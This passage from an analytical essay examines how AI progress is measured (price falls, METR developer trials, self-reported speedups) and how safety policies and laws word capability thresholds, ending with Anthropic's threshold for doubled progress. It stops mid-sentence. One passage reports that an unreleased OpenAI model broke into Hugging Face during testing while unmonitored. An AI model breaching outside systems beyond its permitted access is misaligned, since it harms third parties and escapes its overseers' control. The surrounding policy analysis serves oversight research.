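The rate still depends on the task and the level of performance. Prices fell by a factor of 7 to 10 a year for games and 16 to 19 for maths. For a newly reached level, they fell by a factor of 75 a year at first, but only 4.7 two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new level before competitors catch up. Part of the fall may therefore come from shrinking profit margins rather than better technology. Nils Lehr adds in a comment on the essay that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, which also lowers prices.

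*The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an even wider range of estimates from other researchers, in which the cost of a correct answer fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one set of maths problems and 3.2 a year on another.

A price index for the whole market gives a much lower number. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used 21,024 posted prices to estimate that the price per token for models of equal capability fell by about 40% a year, or a factor of 1.7, between January 2025 and July 2026. Statistical agencies often track the prices of products that stay on sale. That method showed a fall of only 7%, because companies mostly offered better value by releasing new models. Roodman and Bye's figure is higher partly because they track only the cheapest model at each capability level, while Zhu's index also includes expensive models.

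Zhu's method also depends on the spacing of the capability scale, not just the order of the models, because it estimates capability from many benchmarks and then works out how price varies with capability. When Zhu removed six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models hardly changed (the correlation was 0.998). But the estimated yearly fall in the logarithm of price shrank by 0.40 and 0.51 in two versions of the estimate, which is a large change compared with the main estimate of 0.51. In a third version, it shrank by only 0.17.

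Most buyers want completed tasks rather than tokens, and a new model may cost less per token but use more tokens to complete a task. Zhu could not establish that the price per completed task had fallen, though the data covered too few of the cheapest models to rule out a 13-fold fall per year.

### Trials of developers

Researchers can measure how much time AI saves by comparing how long the same job takes with and without it. In one early trial, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers had to write a simple web server as quickly as possible, some with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that Copilot cut the time by 56%. But they point out that this task is unlike most software work, and that the AI's training data probably included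 many similar programs.

Becker and colleagues, at METR, tested AI on ordinary work instead. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on the study's large open-source projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average. For each task, the researchers decided at random, with even odds, whether the developer could use AI. Most of those who used it chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

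Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. As a multiple, they were 0.84 times as fast with AI, but thought they had been 1.25 times as fast. Economics experts had predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

In August 2025, METR (2026) began a follow-up with newer AI tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial.

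| Group | Change in time with AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Follow-up, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both follow-up intervals include zero effect, but METR thinks the real savings were probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, so the trial missed speedups of up to ten times. Selection may have affected the first trial too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that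 seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

Some developers also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running. METR is considering other designs, but these have problems too. For example, it could assign each developer to use AI on all of their tasks or on none. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but those who rely on AI would be even less likely to join.

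### Self-reported multiples

Surveys don't need a comparison group that works without AI, but they rely on respondents to imagine working without it. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable respondents' work had become, the medians were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording.

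The answers can differ because AI changes which tasks people choose. Suppose a researcher used to spend 40 hours a week on experiments. AI cuts the time to build a data dashboard from 20 hours to one but does not speed up experiments. The researcher now spends 35 hours on experiments and five hours on five dashboards. Without AI, that week's work would have taken 135 hours, so the researcher seems 3.4 times as fast. But the old week's work would still take 40 hours, and if the dashboards are of little use, the new week may be worth less than the old one. Economists face the same choice with price indexes, where the result depends on whether they use last year's shopping basket or this year's.

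According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, researchers at Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 made them 2 times as productive (the median answer) and Claude Mythos Preview 4 times (the geometric mean). Todd is sceptical, and cites an estimate of about 1.6 times by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

The surveys behind these numbers were small. The one for Opus 4.6 had fewer than 20 participants, and the one for Mythos was a Slack poll of 130 people. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarse answer options, and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

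It is hard to know how much to discount self-reports. METR knows of only one study that compared them with measured times for the same people, its own 2025 trial. Developers in that trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their reported multiple of 4 would really be about 2.7, but there is no good reason to expect the same factor with different people, tools and tasks. METR's survey also showed other signs of exaggeration. Seven respondents gave at least two estimates of 10 times or more. METR could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

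Records of what people did are less subjective, but they can still overstate the gain from AI. METR (2026) analysed transcripts from seven of its technical staff and estimated that AI cut the time needed by a factor of 1.5 to 13 on the tasks where they used it. METR treats this as a soft upper limit on the real gain, because people use AI most where it helps most.

Counting output has a different weakness. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, but this may overstate the gain in research output, because coding is only part of research and AI may write longer code for the same purpose. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, AI coding agents have more than doubled researchers' effective output, though others at METR disagree.

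### Where the multiples stop

All these multiples can vary from task to task for the same two systems, and sometimes there is no finite number. Here are some invented costs:

| Task | Older system | Newer system | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a report | $0.10 | $0.01 | 10 |
| Repair a program | $50 | $0.50 | 100 |
| Prove a difficult theorem | cannot do it | $1,000 | infinite |

A company could truthfully advertise the newer system as 10 times or 100 times cheaper. Neither number reflects the theorem, which may be the most important difference to a mathematician or a safety evaluator. An average multiple would depend on which tasks were included, as a percentage score does, and it would be infinite if the theorem were one of them.

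Comparisons with human work can run into the same limit. As AI takes on longer jobs, the group working without AI needs more time, so METR expects trials to become more expensive. If people could not do the job without AI, no trial could measure the time saved.

A multiple at fixed performance also can't be converted into "N times more capable", because it compares systems that perform equally well. GPT-5.6 Luna was 725 times cheaper than the o3 model, but both scored 75% on that test. We could instead fix the budget and measure how much better the newer system performs, but the result would again be a score, with all the problems of its scale.

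We could also define capability as effective compute, so that one model is twice as capable as another if a specified older method would need twice as much compute to match it. This would be a ratio scale wherever the older method could match the models at all, but a different method could give a different ratio. The measure also wouldn't show which dangerous tasks a model can do. The training-compute thresholds in some laws have the same weakness.

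## How safety policies and laws word their thresholds

A safety threshold only has to separate the AI systems that call for some action from those that don't, so it would seem to need less measurement than a claim that capability doubled. Whether it does depends on the wording. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR's comparison of company policies, lists twelve AI companies that had published one by December 2025. Nine of them set capability thresholds, most often for biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The European Union, California and New York also have thresholds in law. These documents use five kinds of wording:

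| What the threshold refers to | Example | What it takes to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| A named ability | OpenAI: exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | a record of success or failure |
| People or older tools | Anthropic: AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce weapons experts | an order (better, equal or worse) |
| A multiple of a rate of progress | OpenAI: a new generation in "1/5th the wall-clock time" | an interval scale of capability |
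| Training compute | EU AI Act: more than 10²⁵ operations | a ratio scale, which counting provides |
| The probability or size of harm | Google DeepMind: more "expected harm at severe scale" | probabilities, and a count of deaths or dollars |

Companies often revise their policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July and is the fourth revision since the company rewrote the policy in February. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) dates from April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the highest thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI still judged a new model by the existing thresholds.

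### Named abilities

OpenAI's framework has two levels. Models at the High level need safeguards before release, and models at the Critical level also need them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and develop working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers) in many well-protected systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a goal.

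A threshold like this needs no scale of capability, because it depends only on whether the model can do the job. But "can" doesn't specify how often the model must succeed. A model that finds an exploit once in a thousand attempts may be good enough for an attacker who can make a thousand attempts and see which one worked. OpenAI's threshold doesn't specify a success rate, a budget, or how many systems count as "many".

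Ability is also much easier to prove than inability. One working exploit shows that a model can produce one, but a failure may only mean that the testers gave it poor tools or too little time. Even with ideal tools, a model that succeeds in 1% of independent attempts has a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row. Testers would need about 300 straight failures to be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 1%.

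On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI reported that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level, based on several days of internal tests and experts' assessments. After more tests, the company concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold.

If a model is Critical, the framework calls for halting further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had pointed out that those safeguards did not exist yet. In August, OpenAI tightened its security and paused the Astra work that did not meet the new requirements. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also paused about two weeks of training and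 put its largest training run on hold.

OpenAI had reason to act before it was certain, because during testing another of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

Some companies, such as xAI and Magic in METR's comparison, rely more on benchmark scores. A threshold set at a particular benchmark score is easy to apply and needs only an ordinal scale. However, it can only be as good as the evidence that the score separates dangerous systems from those that aren't.

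### People and older tools as a yardstick

Most thresholds for biological weapons concern "uplift", the help a model gives people beyond what they would have without it. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for known types of weapon is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree.

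Researchers can measure uplift by giving one group the model and another group only older tools. Success rates are on a ratio scale, but researchers still have to decide how to compare them. Suppose a model raises novices' chance of completing one step from 1% to 3%, and experts' chance from 40% to 60%. The novices' chance triples and the experts' grows by half, but the experts gain ten times as many percentage points. Which gain is more dangerous depends on how many novices and experts would try.

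Evaluators can't let volunteers build a real weapon, so their evidence covers only parts of the process. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran uplift trials with novices, tested whether the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and used a public biology benchmark called LAB-Bench. OpenAI judged that, without safeguards, its deep research system was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

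The fixed baseline year keeps small gains from accumulating unnoticed. If a company compared each model only with the one before, ten successive gains of 20% might each look harmless, though together they would make about a sixfold increase. But an old baseline gets harder to observe every year. Few students today have learned biology with only the tools of 2021, and METR's trials of software developers showed that people are reluctant to give up AI once they depend on it.

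Under Microsoft's policy, a model is at the High level if it gives a meaningful uplift to an expert working on a new threat, or to a moderately skilled person working on a known one. Treating these cases as equivalent resembles conjoint measurement, where two attributes, here the person's skill and the threat's novelty, jointly produce one effect. Microsoft chose its equivalences, though, while conjoint measurement derives them from observed rankings. That is reasonable for a policy, but it makes the levels ordinal, and nothing in the wording implies that the step from Medium to High is as large as the step from High to Critical.

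Thresholds for automated AI research compare models with employees. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if its impact is equivalent to giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to how those researchers worked in 2024. No company has given every researcher such a human assistant, so the effect of doing so has to be estimated. A trial could provide an estimate by giving some researchers a human assistant and others the model.

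Anthropic's models can meet its research threshold in two ways. One is to be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The cost limit is on a ratio scale, but the rest of this criterion requires only a judgement that the models would do the work at least as well as the staff. To estimate smaller effects on research, Anthropic has used the staff surveys that METR criticised.

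### Rates of progress

OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement has a "leading indicator", which is an AI agent that is better than human research scientists, and a "lagging indicator", which is a multiple of speed. A model meets the lagging indicator if it causes a "generational" improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI's example is an improvement equivalent to the step from its o1 model to o3, made in four weeks.

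Weeks are on a ratio scale, so "a fifth of the time" seems well defined, but "equivalent" is harder to apply. OpenAI can't repeat the step from o1 to o3, so it has to judge whether a later step, between two much stronger models, is as large. That means comparing two differences in capability, which requires an interval scale.

If the threshold is progress equal to the step from o1 to o3 every four weeks, a company could be far above it by one estimate on the Epoch Capabilities Index and well below it by another. That rate would be 47 points a year on the early version of the index and 58 on the later one. Because o3's score is so uncertain, one "generation" could be anything from about 2 to 7 points, even if o1's score were exact.

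The other way to meet Anthropic's research threshold is to double the rate of progress, which has to be measured on the same kind of scale. The multiple is lower than OpenAI's, but the baseline is different, so we can't tell from the multiples alone which company would have to act first.

### Training compute

Legislators need a threshold that companies can check without testing their models. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train is presumed to pose a systemic risk. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, cover models that took more than 10²⁶ operations.

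Developers can work out a model's training compute from their own records. A common estimate is six operations per parameter for each token of training text, so a model with 100 billion parameters would pass the European threshold at about 17 trillion tokens.

The American compute threshold is exactly ten times the European one, but the difference in capability is only a little over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, if other models improve with compute as Llama models did. The capability that each threshold corresponds to also changes over time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about 15 months, and models that have it will start to fall below the European threshold as well.

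The European law sets its capability threshold at matching or exceeding the most advanced models, which is an ordinal comparison with a standard that moves as those models improve. A company whose model is above the compute line can therefore argue that it falls short of the capability threshold, and the European Commission can designate a model below the line as meeting it.

California's SB 53 uses compute and annual revenue to determine which companies have to publish a safety framework. It lets those companies define their own thresholds for "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", so these thresholds can be vague even though compute can be counted precisely.

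*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that developers compare models by how well they predict text, and use the results in shared safety standards. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and can be read as the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. A loss of 2.3 is a perplexity of about 10. If the lowest achievable loss is 1.9, as Gundlach and colleagues estimated for their text, perplexity can't fall below 6.7 on that text. A rule that allowed each company to halve its perplexity once would then never stop a company that started at 10, because it could not reach 5.

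A limit set at a fixed perplexity on a fixed text would avoid this problem, though it wouldn't show which dangerous tasks a model can do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for such a metric. He also quotes a METR staff member who is unsure that perplexity is the right metric for pacing AI development but prefers it to compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

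Eight days after Pachocki's essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* set out Altman and Brockman's proposal to limit AI relative to people. The limits would be "evolving", and a commentary by Downes (2026) dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh for a first proposal, but an evolving limit needs a value at each date before anyone can exceed it.

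### Probability and size of harm

A risk threshold limits the probability or size of harm rather than the level of capability. "Twice the risk" is meaningful because deaths and dollars are on ratio scales and probability has fixed ends at 0 and 1.

The documents are fairly specific about the size of the harm, though they differ greatly. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Anthropic's threshold for new types of weapon concerns events at least comparable to COVID-19.

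Safety policies and laws are much less specific about the probability of harm than about its size. OpenAI tracks a danger if it can identify a "plausible" path to severe harm, and Anthropic recommends that developers show that catastrophic harm won't become "significantly more likely". Google DeepMind comes closest to combining probability and size. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework sets the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons where a model's help results in additional "expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is probability multiplied by size, so a one-in-ten chance of 1,000 deaths and a one-in-10,000 chance of a million deaths both count as 100 expected deaths. But the wording gives no number for either the expected harm or "severe".

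A capability test alone can't show that a model has crossed a threshold based on the probability of harm, because that probability also depends on attackers and defences. Companies therefore define their thresholds in terms of capabilities. Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and sets its thresholds at the minimum capabilities a model would need to do so.

Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Measure 4.1 of the Code similarly asks them to define tiers of systemic risk in terms of capabilities, and lets them add estimates of risk. The tiers must be "measurable", and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached.

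The Code doesn't require a ratio scale, or even an interval scale. I think an ordinal rubric or a named ability could satisfy it, as long as competent evaluators with the same evidence would usually agree on the tier. Requiring a tier that hasn't been reached is useful even with a crude scale, because it ensures there is always a higher threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no cybersecurity level above Critical, so it can't distinguish Astra from a later, much more dangerous model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also has separate risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

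### Where "significant" puts the line

Many of these thresholds depend on a word such as "significantly", "substantially" or "meaningful", and better measurement can't settle what such a word means. Suppose a perfect trial shows that a model raises novices' chance of success from 5% to 10%. Two evaluators could accept that result, yet one might call the increase significant because the chance doubled, while the other might disagree because 90% of the novices still fail.

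The statistical meaning of "significant" doesn't help either, because whether a model crossed the threshold would depend on the size of the trial. With 100 people in each group, a difference between 5% and 10% could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 in each group, the same difference would be highly significant, although the model would be no more dangerous.

Companies can reasonably defend vague wording. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they are flexible while people are still learning how to assess AI risks. A precise number could turn out to be wrong, or developers could train a model to score just below it on the test. But flexible wording lets the company that would have to pay for the safeguards decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

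Anthropic has made one of its thresholds more specific without using a number. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026) set the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons at AI that could "significantly help" attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. By July, the threshold was a model that a well-resourced team could use to do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

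Footnotes explain most of the remaining vague terms. "A small number" means hundreds, for example, and the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. "Otherwise" means in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Evaluators can still disagree about whether the team would need the specialist, but they would be judging the same scenario.

It is hard to tell whether the new threshold is stricter overall. Replacing an expert is probably a higher bar than significantly helping a team. But the April version covered only weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, while the July version also covers weapons that could do comparable damage.

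### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's earlier policy tied each capability threshold to safeguards that had to be in place before a model crossed it, and implied that the company would pause if it couldn't provide them. When Anthropic replaced this policy in February 2026, it acknowledged that the thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected, according to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*.

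In the current version of its safety policy, Anthropic writes that it can't yet say in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It instead recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold, and concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what a good argument is.

The rewrite also changed the thresholds for AI research. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy had two. The first was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and the second was the ability to dramatically accelerate progress. The February version kept only an acceleration threshold, defined as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic therefore dropped the threshold it could have tested by giving a model and a new employee the same assignments, and kept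 the one that needs an interval scale. The current policy says it may make sense to add earlier or "easier-to-measure" thresholds.

Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, at first viewed the rewrite rather negatively. They were most concerned that Anthropic no longer implied it would pause, which makes it more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Some critics accused Anthropic of making the old commitment look more binding than it was, since a footnote had always allowed exceptions.

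Williams and Freund became more positive on closer reading. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised a public Risk Report every three to six months, which would also cover some models it uses only internally. Williams and Freund think it is better for the company to be honest about constraints than to leave in place a promise it would not follow. But they note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, which they compare to grading its own homework.

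Anthropic made the change partly because the old thresholds gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed them, since doing so could require very costly safeguards or even a pause. The incentive matters most when a threshold is ambiguous, because the company can then decide in its own favour without misreporting any result. Reducing the consequences of declaring a crossing should make the declarations more honest, but it also weakens the threshold, which was meant to make the company act.

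Crossing the research threshold still has some consequences. The policy then classes the model as "highly capable", and Anthropic must get an outside review of any Risk Report on it that leaves out important information. If Anthropic also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it has committed to delay development and deployment as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

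## Anthropic's threshold of doubled AI progress

According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold of doubled AI progress in its safety policy. The statement appeared in a revised prospectus, the document a company files with regulators before selling shares to the public. The day before, Anthropic had published a finding that it did not consider Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, to have met the threshold. Both can be true because the threshold concerns the pace of improvement from model to model, and Anthropic can meet it either by observing a doubling or by expecting one.

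### How the definition changed

Anthropic had trouble applying its thresholds for AI research even before the February 2026 rewrite. On 10 February it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force. But Anthropic (2026) admitted that it was getting harder to rule this out with confidence, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy set the new threshold at AI that could "compress two years" of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI doubles the rate at which capabilities improve or that it doubles researchers' productivity. In version 3.1, on 2 April, Anthropic chose the first meaning and called the change a clarification that did not significantly alter the policy. But the two meanings differ greatly. Researchers who get twice as much done still have the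 same chips for training models and running experiments, so the models improve less than twice as fast.

Version 3.4, in force since July, defines a doubling as "as much progress in one year" as two years would bring "at baseline". Zinner lists the conditions that go with it:

- Anthropic compares the pace with two baselines. One is the progress it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and the other is the fastest extended progress it has observed without them.
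- It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- It must seem likely that continuing the trend would produce even greater acceleration.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the factor of two. On Epoch AI's public index, the best models improved about 1.85 times as fast after the spring of 2024 as before. If the earlier rate is typical of 2018–2024, progress in 2025 was already close to double that baseline. Yet Anthropic is fairly confident that its own speed-up in 2025 came mainly from factors other than AI. The second baseline in version 3.4 addresses this, because a fast period without much help from AI raises the rate that must be doubled. Doubling the rate after the spring of 2024 would mean 3.7 times the rate before it.

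### The August Risk Report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a Risk Report on the models it had in mid-July. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic described the threshold as a doubling of the pace of progress "beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates" and judged that it had not yet been reached. The company wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". Anthropic was less confident than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

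METR also read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator, a measure that should move before the change appears in finished models, implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

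The suggestion seems fair. On an index that normally gains 15 points a year, the difference between 1.97 and 2 times the usual pace is less than half a point a year, and nobody can measure AI progress that precisely. "Less than two" was true, but a reader could easily take it to mean well below two.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. METR had been harsher about the February report. In May, it found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, partly because Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially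 before AI fully automated it (METR, 2026).

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The review was part of a larger project, for which METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

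The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the rate of improvement since October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent rate compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
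| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | around 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

METR offers two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would account for part of the apparent acceleration, and 1.4 would then probably be nearer the truth. Or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case their scores are misleading and 1.9 is the better estimate.

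A small change in one score can greatly change the measured speed-up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic's best model scores 130 in October 2024, 140 in October 2025 and 159 in October 2026. The gains are 10 and 19 points, so progress became 1.9 times as fast. If a rival's model had already scored 142 in October 2025, the best scores overall would be 130, 142 and 159. The gains would then be 12 and 17 points, and progress would have become only 1.4 times as fast. The difference is large because the two extra points increase the first gain and reduce the second. A line fitted through many models is less sensitive to any one score, but an error shared by all the older scores could still shift the result this much.

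Unreleased models raised the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, traces it from at least 1.5 in the system card for Opus 5.5 (the document Anthropic publishes about a model's abilities and risks) to about 1.7 in a later card and 1.9 once METR added recent internal models. With only the released models, one could argue that progress had jumped once, when Mythos arrived, and otherwise kept its usual pace. In the invented example, a single jump of 9 points on top of the usual 10 would also give 159. Such a jump could meet the test of two years' progress in one, but it would give little reason to expect further acceleration, which the policy also requires. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule out a single jump as the explanation.

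METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. But much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to work that is harder to judge.

Readers can't check most of this. METR writes that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the unpublished case is stronger than the published one. That could be right, since METR was free to state its main conclusions and to say which of them depended on redacted material. But METR also says that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations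 were very uncertain how to combine it.

### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic revised its account of the threshold twice in the prospectus. In the original, filed on 26 October, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

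Letting expectations count toward the threshold makes sense because benchmark scores reflect how well research went months earlier. By the time they confirm a doubling, the company has already done the research that the threshold was supposed to govern. Anthropic's admission that it missed an acceleration in the past also supports acting on a forecast.

Outsiders have no forecast to examine. Zinner points out that Anthropic has not said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. METR saw forecasts for a future model, but Anthropic redacted them. Without a quantity and a date, the announcement could hardly turn out to be wrong. If Anthropic had predicted that its index would gain at least 30 points by a certain date, anyone with the scores could check the prediction on that date.

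It is also unclear which model the decision applies to. The policy attaches the consequences to particular models, but the pace of progress is measured across a series of models. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic calls its finding that this model has not met the threshold "uncertain". It is more definite about the other way to meet the threshold, writing that the model does not seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic says it is still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

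### The same scores on other scales

The 1.9 figure is a ratio of two slopes, so it is meaningful only if AECI is an interval scale. Here are the invented scores again, with two rescalings that keep every model in the same order. The results in the second row are divided by the first system's value to keep the numbers small.

| Scale | October 2024 | October 2025 | October 2026 | Second gain against the first |
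|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index, x | 130 | 140 | 159 | 1.9 times |
| 2^(x/5) | 1 | 4 | 55.7 | about 17 times |
| ln(x − 120) | 2.30 | 3.00 | 3.66 | about 0.96 times |

On the second scale, the gains are 3 and 51.7, so progress became about 17 times as fast. On the third scale, the gains are 0.69 and 0.67, so progress slowed slightly.

The second scale has some empirical basis. When Epoch AI launched its public index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that relationship held for these models, the middle row would show their time horizons as multiples of the first model's. Someone who measures capability by the length of task a model can complete would then say that progress had sped up 17-fold. The third scale measures progress as proportional growth above a score of 120. The models are 10, 20 and 39 points above 120, so the distance roughly doubles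 each year and the pace hardly changes. The choice of 120 is arbitrary, but benchmark scores alone don't justify treating equal steps on the index as equal progress either. That treatment depends on the assumed shape of the curve that links capability to scores.

METR's 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in the slopes on AECI's current spacing. A different spacing could put the result well outside that interval in either direction. Epoch AI repeated its analysis of its public data with four rules for choosing and dating models, such as counting only models that set a record or only the main numbered releases, and its broad conclusions did not change. This makes it less likely that the acceleration depends on which releases people count, but all four versions kept the index's spacing, so they did not test the effect of changing it.

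### What two baseline years would have reached

Under the policy, progress has doubled if one year brought as much as two years would have brought at baseline. This definition doesn't mention slopes, and we can read it as a question about order. Imagine a second Anthropic that started in October 2025 with the same models, staff and chips, but without significant help from AI, and released its best model in October 2027. If the real Anthropic had a model at least as capable by October 2026, it would have met the definition. Evaluators would only have to rank the two models, so changing the scale of the scores wouldn't affect the answer as long as the order stayed the same.

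This makes the policy's definition much better than "progress doubled" on its own. It still requires ranking the two models, which may be impossible if one is better at programming and the other at biology. The larger difficulty is that the second company does not exist, so somebody has to extend the baseline to estimate what it would have built.

In the invented example, the baseline year is the first one, from 130 to 140. If we assume that progress without AI would have continued at the same pace, the level after two more years depends on the scale on which the pace stays the same:

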